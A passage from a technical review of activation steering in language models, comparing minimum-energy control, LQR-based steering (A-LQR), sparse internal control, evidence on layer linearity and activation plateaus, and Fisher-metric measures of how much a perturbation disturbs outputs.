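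Some methods add a fixed vector at every layer, regardless of what was already done at earlier layers. In the original example, adding $(0.5, 0.5)$ both before and after the layer raises the final readout by 2.75, nearly three times the intended amount. Methods such as LiSeCo avoid much of this by measuring the readout before they act. However, if an earlier correction will change the final readout but doesn't yet show up on the next layer's probe, they will correct again for a change that was already going to happen.

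Amo Alonso, who co-wrote the LiSeCo paper, and Pavone acknowledge this limitation. They describe choosing the smallest correction at each layer as "a per-layer relaxation of the horizon-wide control problem". They name coordination across layers as the natural next step, so that a method concentrates its corrections where they matter most.

Such coordination needs the Jacobians of all the later layers, which depend on the activation. Tamekue, Yu and Ching (2026), in *Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems*, explain that no single fixed Gramian can provide this coordination for nonlinear systems in general, because the Gramian depends on the path the state takes, and that path depends on the inputs the Gramian is meant to determine.

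They solve this iteratively. They start with a guess at the input, follow the path it produces, compute a Gramian-like matrix along that path, use the matrix to get a new input, and repeat. Under conditions they set out, the guesses converge on the input that uses the least energy in the class they consider. Their examples are small, including a unicycle and other systems that move in a plane. For a language model, repeating this process for every token would be slow, so a practical method needs to compute the Jacobians once and reuse them.

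### The linear quadratic regulator

Minimum-energy control has to hit its target exactly, however much energy that takes, and it places no value on where the state goes along the way. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from Rudolf Kalman's work in 1960, replaces the exact target with a trade-off. Let $e(k)$ be the error at step $k$, meaning the state minus its target. LQR chooses the inputs that minimize

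$$J = e(N)^\top Q_N\, e(N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[e(k)^\top Q\, e(k) + u(k)^\top R\, u(k)\right]$$

when the error evolves as $e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) + u(k)$. The matrix $Q$ sets the price of being off target along the way, $Q_N$ sets the price of being off target at the end, and $R$ sets the price of pushing. Multiplying all three by the same number changes nothing, so only their relative sizes matter.

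The method works backward from the end. Let $S(k)$ be the matrix for which $e^\top S(k)\, e$ is the lowest possible cost of finishing from step $k$ with error $e$. At the last step there is nothing left to do, so $S(N) = Q_N$. One step earlier, the best input minimizes the price of the push plus the cost of whatever error remains:

$$u^\top R\, u + (A e + u)^\top S(k+1)\,(A e + u)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

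$$u(k) = -K(k)\,e(k), \qquad K(k) = \left(S(k+1) + R\right)^{-1} S(k+1)\,A(k)$$

Putting this input back into the cost gives the matrix for step $k$:

$$S(k) = Q + A(k)^\top\left[S(k+1) - S(k+1)\left(S(k+1)+R\right)^{-1}S(k+1)\right]A(k)$$

This is the Riccati recursion. Repeating it down to the first step yields a gain matrix $K(k)$ for every layer. (Here "gain" has its engineering meaning, the factor that turns a measured error into a push.)

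Suppose each matrix is a single number, with $A = 2$, $S(k+1) = 1$ and $R = 1$. Then $K = 1$. The layer alone would turn an error of 1 into 2, and the controller adds $-1$, which removes half of it. If $R$ were 0, so that the size of the controller's push was not penalized, $K$ would be 2 and the controller would remove the whole error.

The two-layer example shows how LQR relates to minimum energy. Suppose the only penalties are the control energy and $q$ times the squared shortfall in the final readout. The best plan then raises the readout by

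$$r = \rho\,\frac{q\,c^\top W c}{1 + q\,c^\top W c}$$

| Penalty $q$ on missing the target | Rise in the readout (target 1) | Control energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.087 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.089 |

At $q = 1$, the plan falls 8% short of the target and uses 16% less energy than reaching it would. As $q$ grows, the plan approaches the minimum-energy one. Minimum-energy control is therefore the limiting case of LQR in which errors along the way carry no penalty, all pushes are weighted equally, and the penalty for missing the final readout's target goes to infinity.

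### How A-LQR steers a model

Skifstad and colleagues apply LQR to language models in a method called Activation-LQR, or A-LQR. It steers the activation at the last token position after every layer, in these steps:

1. **Choose directions and setpoints.** At each layer, the direction $v_k$ is the difference of means from the last section, scaled to length 1. The setpoint for the readout $v_k \cdot z_k$ is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the original length of that difference and the user chooses $\lambda$.
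2. **Compute Jacobians.** They linearize each layer around the mean activation for the desired behavior, which gives one matrix $A_k$ per layer.
3. **Set the penalties.** They choose $Q$, $R$ and the final penalty by trial and error on a toxicity task, then reuse the same values for truthfulness and for steering toward arbitrary concepts.
4. **Run the Riccati recursion.** It goes backward from the last layer and produces a gain matrix $K_k$ for each layer. They do this once, before any text is generated.
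5. **Steer.** At each layer, the method measures the readout and adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

The method repeats the last step for every new token without recomputing the Jacobians. This is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one prompt to another, and Skifstad and colleagues present evidence that it is.

Both $K_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed before the model runs, so the perturbation at each layer always lies along $K_k v_k$, and only its size and sign depend on the text. For a single concept, storing one vector per layer would be enough, but Skifstad and colleagues keep the full matrices, which take up about 2 GB for Llama 3 8B.

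A-LQR accounts for later layers through $K_k$. The minimum-norm correction before layer $k$ would be $(\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)v_k$. A-LQR instead estimates what this correction would have become after passing through the layer, reduces the parts that later layers make unimportant or that would take too large an intervention to fix, and adds the result after the layer. In the single-number example above, a readout that is 2 below its setpoint has a minimum-norm correction of 2. The layer would double that to 4, but with $K = 1$ A-LQR adds 2 after the layer.

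### Why A-LQR mixes the two criteria

A-LQR sets the target for each activation to the nearest point with the right readout, which is the minimum-norm solution. It then uses LQR to compute how hard to push toward that point, given the penalty on pushing and how the later layers will change the activation. The nearest point isn't generally the one that takes the least energy to reach.

The two-layer example gives a sense of the difference. The shortest final change that raises the readout by 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Reaching exactly that point with pushes at both places takes an energy of at least

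$$x^\top W^{-1} x = \frac{0.25}{10} + \frac{0.25}{1.25} = 0.225$$

This is two and a half times the minimum energy for the readout, because the plan moves the second entry by 0.5 even though the layer shrinks pushes on that entry. But the final activation moves by only 0.71 instead of 0.90. A controller that targets the nearest point and then saves energy in reaching it uses less than half the energy of steering only at the end and produces the same final change. That may well be a sensible compromise, but it is neither the minimum-norm plan for each layer nor the minimum-energy plan for the readout.

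The penalties determine which criterion dominates. If $Q$ is very large compared with $R$, the factor $(S+R)^{-1}S$ in the gain approaches the identity matrix, and $K_k$ approaches $A_k$. To first order, the perturbation after the layer is then what the minimum-norm correction before the layer would become after passing through it. In that limit, A-LQR becomes layer-by-layer minimum-norm steering, with no planning for later layers. When $R$ is larger relative to $Q$, the perturbations are smaller and depend more on later layers.

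Skifstad and colleagues tried a range of penalties on the toxicity task. Raising $Q$ reduced toxicity at every value of $\lambda$ they tested, but the variety of words in the output also dropped quickly, until the text became incoherent. Raising the final penalty had similar but weaker effects. These results are consistent with the idea that planning helps preserve the text, but they don't isolate the effect of planning. A larger $Q$ also makes the perturbations stronger, which might damage the text whether or not the controller plans ahead.

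LQR's guarantee of optimality doesn't carry over fully to A-LQR either. The guarantee assumes that the error after a layer is the error before it, transformed by the Jacobian, plus the push. But A-LQR measures a new error at each layer, against a new setpoint and along a new direction. An error along $v_k$ becomes one along $A_k v_k$ after the layer, which may not line up with $v_{k+1}$. The controller doesn't measure any part that doesn't line up, even if that part affects the output.

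Skifstad and colleagues also point out that A-LQR limits the size of the perturbation used to reach a chosen setpoint, rather than minimizing toxicity itself. They would therefore not expect it to beat a simpler feedback controller when the setpoint is mild and easy to reach, and they expect planning to matter more when the target is extreme.

A-LQR plans over the layers of a single forward pass and does not account for each generated token becoming part of the input for the next. A plan that uses the least energy for each token may not use the least over a whole response, since a stronger push on an early token could make later ones unnecessary. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat generation as a separate process with its own time steps, in which the controller has to consider all the remaining tokens. One formulation they describe penalizes both total effort and the finished text's distance from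 its goal. Its exact solution is a function over every possible state of the partly written text, which is infeasible to compute for a real model, so its developers trained a network to approximate it.

### Energy as a budget

A-LQR penalizes energy and allows a push in any direction at every layer. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, starts from a small set of candidate interventions and limits the energy they can use. Each candidate is a site in the model, such as an attention head at one token position, together with a direction to push in. The task is to choose a few candidates and a strength $\beta_v$ for each.

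Zhang defines energy as the squared norm of the perturbation, added up over sites and averaged over prompts. This can be written as

$$E(\beta) = \beta^\top M \beta$$

where each entry of $M$ is the average inner product of two directions at the same site, or zero if they are at different sites. (Zhang uses the letter $W$ for this matrix, but it is not the controllability Gramian.) The off-diagonal entries matter because two pushes in similar directions at one site reinforce each other, and together cost more than the sum of their separate energies.

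An intervention is acceptable if it meets three conditions in the real model, not just in the linear approximation:

- The readouts come close enough to their targets.
- Outputs on a separate set of prompts change by no more than a set amount.
- The energy stays within a budget $\kappa$.

Zhang looks for the acceptable intervention with the lowest combination of selection penalty and energy. If every item has the same penalty, this favors interventions that use few items.

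To find candidates, Zhang uses Jacobians to estimate how much each item on the menu would change each readout on each prompt. These estimates form the columns of a matrix $G$. If $q$ is the list of desired changes, the linear version of the problem is to find strengths with $G\beta = q$. When this has a solution and $M$ is invertible, the strengths with the least energy are

$$\beta^\dagger = M^{-1/2}\left(G M^{-1/2}\right)^{+} q$$

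where the superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that gives the shortest solution to a set of linear equations. The energy is at most $\lVert q \rVert^2 / \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $GM^{-1/2}$, a measure of how weakly the menu acts in its least effective direction.

The proof changes coordinates to $y = M^{1/2}\beta$. The energy is then $\lVert y \rVert^2$ and the equations become $GM^{-1/2}y = q$, so the problem is to find the shortest $y$ that satisfies them. Redefining the vector has again turned a minimum-energy problem into a minimum-norm problem. With one prompt, one readout and a menu that includes every coordinate at every step, $M$ is the identity and the least energy is $\rho^2/(c^\top W c)$, the same as the Gramian formula.

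Restricting the available directions usually increases the energy required. If the only available direction in the two-layer example is $(1, 1)$, scaled to length 1, the theorem gives the energy of 0.123 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.089 when every direction is available. The theorem's upper bound can also be loose. Suppose every direction is available and the two final entries are separate readouts. Raising the first entry by 1 while holding the second fixed takes an energy of 0.1, and raising the second by 1 while holding the first fixed takes 0.8. The bound is 0.8 in both cases, so it is exact for the second entry and eight times too high for the first.

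Using one set of strengths for many prompts is harder because each prompt adds at least one equation, and a short menu may not satisfy them all, however much energy is used. Zhang therefore also considers the smallest error that a chosen set of items can achieve within the energy budget. This is closer to LQR's trade-off between error and energy than to minimum-energy control, except that it sets a firm limit on energy, while LQR penalizes it.

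Zhang's analysis also gives a reason to keep energy low that is separate from text quality. The actual change in the readouts differs from the linear prediction by at most $\frac{L}{2}E(\beta)$, where $L$ measures how sharply the model's response curves within the budget. A low-energy intervention is therefore more likely to do what the calculation predicts. However, $L$ varies with the chosen sites, and the bound is weak if $L$ is large, which it could be.

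A low-energy intervention must still meet the limit on changes to other prompts. Zhang tests that limit separately and adds a penalty for predicted changes on those prompts when setting the final strengths. The resulting strengths generally don't minimize energy, because leaving other behavior unchanged may require more of it.

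## Are language models linear enough for these calculations?

A linear approximation of a language model can predict what a small perturbation will do, but it often can't predict how large a perturbation must be to reach a distant target.

The formulas in the last section assume that a layer's Jacobian is about the same for every prompt, and that doubling a perturbation doubles its effect. The most direct evidence for linearity concerns the first assumption, and a model could satisfy it while badly violating the second.

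### How similar are Jacobians from different prompts?

Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, each around the activation from a different prompt, and compared every pair. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions, output directions, and the factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction into its output direction. In every Jacobian a few of these factors were much larger than the rest, so they compared only the $m$ largest:

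$$\text{sim}_m(W, X) = \frac{\lVert (U_W \Sigma_W)^\top U_X \Sigma_X \rVert_*}{\lVert \Sigma_W \rVert_F\,\lVert \Sigma_X \rVert_F}$$

The columns of $U$ are the output directions and $\Sigma$ holds the stretch factors. The numerator is a sum of singular values, and the denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. With $m = 1$, the score is the absolute cosine between the two strongest output directions, so a score of 0.8 would mean an angle of 37°.

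For arbitrary prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle ones. Three other models showed the same general pattern. When Skifstad and colleagues mixed prompts about code with Japanese or jailbreak prompts, Jacobians were more alike within each kind of prompt than between kinds, with some overlap.

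This is real structure, and it makes reusing a Jacobian more reasonable than one might have guessed. But many researchers steer at middle layers, where the reused Jacobian is least reliable. The score also compares only output directions. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W$ and $X$ both affect only the first entry of the output, so they score a perfect 1 with $m = 1$, even though $W$ depends only on the first input and $X$ only on the second. The most effective push before a layer is $A^\top c$, which also depends on the input directions. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a push computed for one prompt is right for another.

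There is a bigger gap. All 50 Jacobians describe natural activations, while steering moves an activation away from where it was. The change in a layer's output between two activations $a$ and $b$ is

$$F(b) - F(a) = \int_0^1 J\big(a + t(b-a)\big)\,(b-a)\,dt$$

so it depends on the Jacobian at every point along the way. The Jacobians at $a$ and $b$ could be identical and small, with nearly all the change happening in a narrow stretch between them.

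### How far can the linear prediction drift?

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that nonlinearity causes. They take the average activations for the desired behavior as a reference path through the layers, and write $d_k$ for the steered activation's deviation from that path at layer $k$. Then

$$\lVert d_k \rVert \le \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,1} \rVert\,\lVert d_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \hat\Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \frac{L_i}{2}\lVert d_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

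The matrix $\hat\Phi$ describes how the layers and the controller together shrink or amplify a deviation. The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because the average activations don't form a path the model would follow by itself. $L_i$ measures how sharply layer $i$ curves.

The usefulness of the bound depends on the squared term. Suppose the controller halves any deviation at each layer, $\varepsilon_i$ is zero and $L_i$ is 0.2. A deviation of 1 then has a bound of 0.6 after one layer and 0.34 after two, while a deviation of 10 has a bound of 15 after one layer and 30 after two. The bound shrinks only if the initial deviation is below 5, so whether the same layers look linear enough depends on how far out the activation starts.

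Applying the bound to a real model requires values for $L_i$. The paper estimates them by running the controller on random prompts, dividing each layer's departure from its linear prediction by the squared deviation, and taking the largest result. With these estimates, the bound held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma 2 2B. However, the largest value in a sample may be below the true maximum, so an unusual prompt could exceed it. On Japanese and jailbreak prompts, the linearization error rose and the bound became looser, but tracking stayed stable.

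The theorem also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, so it doesn't directly cover A-LQR, which measures only one direction at each layer.

Good steering results don't settle whether language models are linear enough either, because a controller that measures its error at every layer can do well with a crude approximation of the model. Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with a simpler controller that pursues the same setpoints using only the measured errors, with no Jacobians. On highly toxic prompts, both controllers can cut Llama 3.2 1B's toxic outputs to about 1%, but A-LQR does better on the share of distinct word pairs, a rough check against repetitive text, with 0.48 against 0.40. In Gemma 2 2B, the simpler controller reached 0.4% toxicity with a share of 0.58, and A-LQR reached 1.0% with 0.56. Exploiting linearity therefore brought no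 clear gain on this test in Gemma, the model with the most detailed evidence of local linearity.

### Activation plateaus

Other researchers have studied the second question directly, by perturbing an activation by increasing amounts and measuring the effect on the output. In *Interim research report* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel took the last token's activation before the second layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and rotated it in a random direction, keeping its norm fixed. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 0.68 of its norm. When they rotated artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose almost immediately.

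Some of that flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure. It grows with the square of a small change in the output, so its curve starts flat even if the scores behind the probabilities respond linearly. The contrast with artificial activations is more informative because both kinds were measured the same way.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by measuring Euclidean distance in the final layer. The study perturbed 1,000 activations in steps of 0.5; a typical activation had a norm of about 56. At first this distance grew slowly and linearly, then it rose sharply. On average, it rose fastest at a perturbation norm of about 21 (37% of a typical activation's norm) toward another real activation, and about 26 (47%) toward an artificial one. A similar initial plateau might help explain why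 the perturbations in Davaripour's shutdown experiment, which were capped at 20%, so rarely changed an answer, though that experiment used a different model and a direction chosen for its effect.

Plateaus like GPT-2's also appear in OLMo and Qwen2 models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. The output typically stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped partway through, and then stayed close to the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly.

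Some trained models' responses were also nearly linear. Qwen2 0.5B's output changed at a roughly constant rate as its activations moved between those for a sentence containing "a cloud of mist" and those for the same sentence with "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that similar prompts share one region. They also found that the jump was smoother, though still substantial, when they intervened after the seventh layer instead of the first. Most steering happens well after the first layer, so the problem is probably milder for steering than in the sharpest published curves.

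These early studies from 2024 mostly used small models, and later work has changed some of their conclusions. Heimersheim has lost confidence in one companion finding, that directions toward real activations are especially sensitive, because a better baseline may explain much of the difference. Janiak and colleagues also named Gemma as a notable exception to their results, but in June 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models, with widths that depend on the direction of the push (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*). The exception therefore doesn't cover all Gemma models, though it may still apply to Gemma 2 2B, the source of Skifstad and colleagues' main evidence.

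### How nearly linear layers add up to a jump

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect through the layers of GPT-2 Large in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*. The plateaus got flatter and the boundary got sharper as the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement increased. When they froze each MLP's output at its average over all the steps, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing attention made little difference, and a version of the model without its usual normalization had nearly the same curves. The overall size of the MLPs' Jacobians also spiked at the boundary.

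This fits with the Jacobian study better than it might seem to. Suppose every layer acts on some quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 by

$$g(x) = 0.8x + 0.2\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

The output of one such layer is always within 0.02 of $x$, and its slope stays between 0.8 and 1.1, so the layer would look close to linear if we compared slopes at different inputs. But after 30 layers, an input of 0.4 becomes 0.01 and an input of 0.6 becomes 0.99. The slope across all 30 layers is about 0.001 at the two ends of the input range and 17 in the middle.

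Real layers do much more than this, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes the pull toward particular regions in more detail. But the example shows why evidence about single layers can't justify multiplying 30 Jacobians and relying on the product to predict the effect of a large perturbation.

### How output probabilities change with strength

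The softmax at the end of a language model would be nonlinear even if every layer were linear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (February 2026), study a simplified model in which the softmax is the only nonlinearity. Each context has its own freely chosen activation, and one matrix turns that activation into token scores. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that each token belongs to exactly one concept, and that the steering vector is a difference of means.

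Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. The probability of $z$ at strength $\alpha$ then works out as

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average, weighted by probability. But steering keeps raising that average, so most tokens rise, peak and fall. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. Here is an example with three tokens:

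| Strength $\alpha$ | Token with $M = 0$ | Token with $M = 2$ | Token with $M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |

Extrapolating linearly from the slope at zero predicts that the last token will reach 41% at a strength of about 14, but it does so at 2. A controller can avoid this error by targeting the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which changes by the same amount with every unit of $\alpha$. This removes the curvature caused by the softmax, but not any caused by the layers.

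Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive two more results in this model. The target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. The average prediction loss over the training data rises, for small $\alpha$, as

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{Var}}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

where $\overline{\text{Var}}(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$, because a perfectly trained model sits at the minimum of its loss. Halving a small perturbation therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. Like Raj's results, this favors a lower strength along a given direction but doesn't help to choose between directions.

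For actual transformers, they prove a result about the opposite extreme, where $\alpha$ is large. As $\alpha$ grows, the steering vector dominates the residual stream, and the final normalization keeps only its direction. The output therefore approaches a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt.

They tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. The probabilities of individual tokens showed the predicted rise and fall. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around zero steering strength and leveled off at large strengths. The concept's frequency in generated text, as judged by another model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some settings it did not, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

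One mismatch that bears directly on linearity is in which tokens dominate at high steering strength. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the highest $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same in real models when they steered the final layer, but not in general when they steered intermediate layers, because the later layers changed which tokens the perturbation favored.

### Which calculations survive

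If the response curve has a plateau or is S-shaped, its initial slope is a poor predictor of the dose needed to reach a distant target. Suppose a perturbation of size $a$ changes the readout by $0.1a + a^3$, and the target is a change of 1. The slope at zero is 0.1, so the linear calculation gives a dose of 10, which would change the readout by 1,001. The correct dose is about 0.97.

Small steps avoid most of this because the error of a linear prediction grows with the square of the perturbation, both in Zhang's bound and in the steering formulas of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026). A researcher can therefore approach a distant target in stages, measuring the slope again each time. *Activation Flow* (2026) does this with two schemes. One moves the target up a little at a time and takes the step that the current Jacobian prescribes. The other also checks where the output has actually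 got to and corrects for the difference. Applied to the example, they give:

| Calculation | Total dose | Change in readout (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the slope at zero | 10 | 1,001 |
| Ten steps, measuring the slope each time | 1.24 | 2.02 |
| Ten steps, measuring the slope and correcting the error | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Most of the remaining error in the second row comes from the first step, when the slope is still misleadingly low. Measuring the actual effect corrects this error.

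*FishBack* (2026) steers in 30 steps but computes the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores only once. At each step it recomputes only how the output probabilities respond to those scores. Recomputing the Jacobian every time took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the error it corrected. For those perturbations, at least, the Jacobian from the starting point remained good enough to use along the whole path.

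A linear approximation predicts the direction of the smallest perturbation more reliably than its size. If a readout depends only on how far an activation moves along one vector, the slope at zero identifies that vector exactly, however curved the response is. But the predicted direction can be wrong when the response curves more along some directions than others. With a second direction added to the example, the effect might be $0.1a + a^3 + 0.2b$. The slope along $b$ is twice the slope along $a$, so the linear minimum-norm solution is $a = 2$, $b = 4$. The shortest perturbation that works is almost entirely along $a$, with a norm of 0.96 instead of 4.5. Such differences in curvature are common in practice. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most curved directions had at least 50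 times the curvature of the least curved.

The pulled-back readout $\Phi^\top c$ is therefore a sound guide to the next small push, and the formulas for dividing effort between layers also hold at that scale. The minimum energy $\rho^2 / (c^\top W c)$ is much less trustworthy when $\rho$ is large. In the one-dimensional example, the formula gives 100, but an energy of 0.94 is enough. A researcher who wants one large perturbation is better off taking the direction from the Jacobian and finding the size by running the model at several strengths.

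## Is Euclidean length the right measure of what a perturbation costs?

Euclidean length is a poor measure of how much a perturbation disturbs the rest of a model's output, because it treats a unit of movement as equally harmful in every direction. Next-token predictions respond strongly to a few directions and hardly at all to most, so the perturbation that disturbs the output least is often not the shortest. Length still matters because the better measures of disturbance are only reliable for perturbations that aren't too long.

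### Measuring the change in the output

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much a small perturbation changes the next-token probabilities. The perturbation shifts every token's score, and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the variance of those shifts, with each token weighted by its probability.

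Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.005. Raising both scores by 0.1 gives a divergence of zero, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Entesari and colleagues steer just before the model computes its token scores. *FishBack* extends the idea to earlier layers, where most steering takes place. Let $H$ be the matrix for which $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ is the cost of changing the final activation by a small amount $\Delta$. (This is the Fisher information, a standard tool in statistics.) A small perturbation $\delta$ at an earlier layer reaches the end of the model as $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of all the layers in between. Its cost is therefore

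$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,(J\delta)^\top H\,(J\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

The paper calls $G$ the pullback Fisher metric, because $J$ carries the output's measure of cost back to the steered layer.

Now suppose we want to change a concept's readout by $\rho$, and let $q$ be the gradient of that readout at the steered layer. This is the pulled-back readout from the control calculations. The cheapest perturbation minimizes $\frac12\delta^\top G\delta$ subject to $q \cdot \delta = \rho$. At the minimum, no small adjustment that leaves the readout unchanged can lower the cost, so the gradient of the cost, $G\delta$, must point along $q$. That makes $\delta$ a multiple of $G^{-1}q$, and the constraint sets the multiple:

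$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\,G^{-1}q, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\rho^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix or any multiple of it, this becomes $\rho q / \lVert q \rVert^2$, the minimum-norm rule. The rule therefore finds the least disruptive perturbation for every readout only if the output is equally sensitive to perturbations in every direction.

Take $q = (1, 1)$, a required change of 1, and

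$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both entries affect the readout equally, but a change in the first disturbs the output far more.

| Perturbation | Value | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| Cheapest | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The perturbation with the lowest cost is 40% longer than the shortest one, and its cost is about one twenty-fifth as large. A cost of 12.6 is far too large for a small-change formula to be accurate, but both costs shrink in proportion to $\rho^2$, so their ratio is the same for a tiny change.

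The ratio depends on the readout as well as on $G$. If the readout used only the first entry, with $q = (1, 0)$, the shortest perturbation would also be the smallest as measured by $G$. In general the ratio is at most $(a+b)^2/4ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $G$. The example reaches this limit, 25.5, because $q$ gives equal weight to a very sensitive direction and a very insensitive one.

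### A test on verb forms

In trained models, $G$ is far from the identity. For GPT-2 Small, *FishBack* reports a typical condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest) of 50 million to 95 million, depending on the layer. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, out of 768 dimensions. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, though this estimate uses only the 50 strongest directions.

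The experiments steered toward three verb forms, changing "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The researchers measured the concept as the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability, and set targets of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They compared two methods only where both had reached the same target on the same text. They measured damage as the KL divergence over all other tokens, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1.

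To isolate the effect of the metric, they ran the same procedure with $G$ replaced by the identity, so each step followed $q$ itself. The table covers every GPT-2 layer tested and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Identity compared with $G$ | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of off-target KL divergence | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.03 to 1.82 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 1.38 to 4.84 |
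| Cases where using $G$ did less damage | 80% | 70% | 87% |

The less damaging steps were also longer. The method fixes the component of each step along $q$ at 30% of the step's length in GPT-2 and 50% in the larger models. The rest of the step is perpendicular to $q$, in a direction chosen using $G$. To first order, each step is therefore 3.3 times as long as the shortest step with the same effect on the readout in GPT-2, and twice as long in the larger models. This is direct evidence against choosing the shortest perturbation, at least for this kind of concept.

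The method also beat five ways of choosing a fixed direction, including affine steering. Against the difference of means used in contrastive activation addition, the median ratios were 1.42, 2.22 and 1.77. Against whichever of the five did the least damage in each case, they were 1.25, 1.64 and 1.49. The method needed the Jacobian $J$. When the researchers applied $H$ without it at earlier layers of the 8B models, the resulting direction was almost parallel to $q$, and steering along it reached at most 37% of the targets.

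In the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, about three quarters of the way through each, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen were significant after correction for multiple tests. *FishBack* attributes this to smaller condition numbers, which leave less to gain. That doesn't explain the Llama result well, because Llama's condition number barely changed between layer 16 (about 4,000), where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and layer 24 (3,900), where 1 was. A condition number of 3,900 still allows a cost ratio of almost 1,000.

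Holding the share of each step along $q$ fixed may have contributed. In those deepest layers, the direction computed from $G$ typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.87 with $q$, but the method then lowered it to 0.5. This produces 2.5 to 3 times as much sideways movement as the computed direction has, and in the quadratic formula that the method minimizes, more than twice the computed amount is worse than none. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the advantage persisted in middle layers where the overshoot was about twofold.

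### How far the verb results generalize

Verb endings are an unusually clean target because a list of tokens separates the intended change from the side effects. Toxicity and truthfulness have no such list. The researchers also required both verb forms to be single tokens, and kept only contexts where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the chosen verbs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. They scanned between 44,000 and 166,000 passages per concept to find a few hundred such contexts.

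The formula minimizes the total change in the prediction, including the change the user wants. *FishBack* proves that this also minimizes the off-target change, to second order, if the odds between the old and new forms are the same for every verb. The paper argues that three concepts are enough because, under its second-order model, the identity can never do better than $G$ for any concept. But that result covers only the predicted change from small steps, so it can't be used to work out how much off-target damage a large step will do when steering for honesty, for example.

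The comparison also leaves out cases where either method missed its target. On Qwen, following $q$ reached 36% of targets at the early layer and 23% at the middle one, while using $G$ reached 75% and 68%. The 2.45 figure comes from 165 of the 600 cases run at those layers. It may understate the advantage of $G$ if the shortest steps succeeded mainly in easy cases, but we can't tell from these data whether they did.

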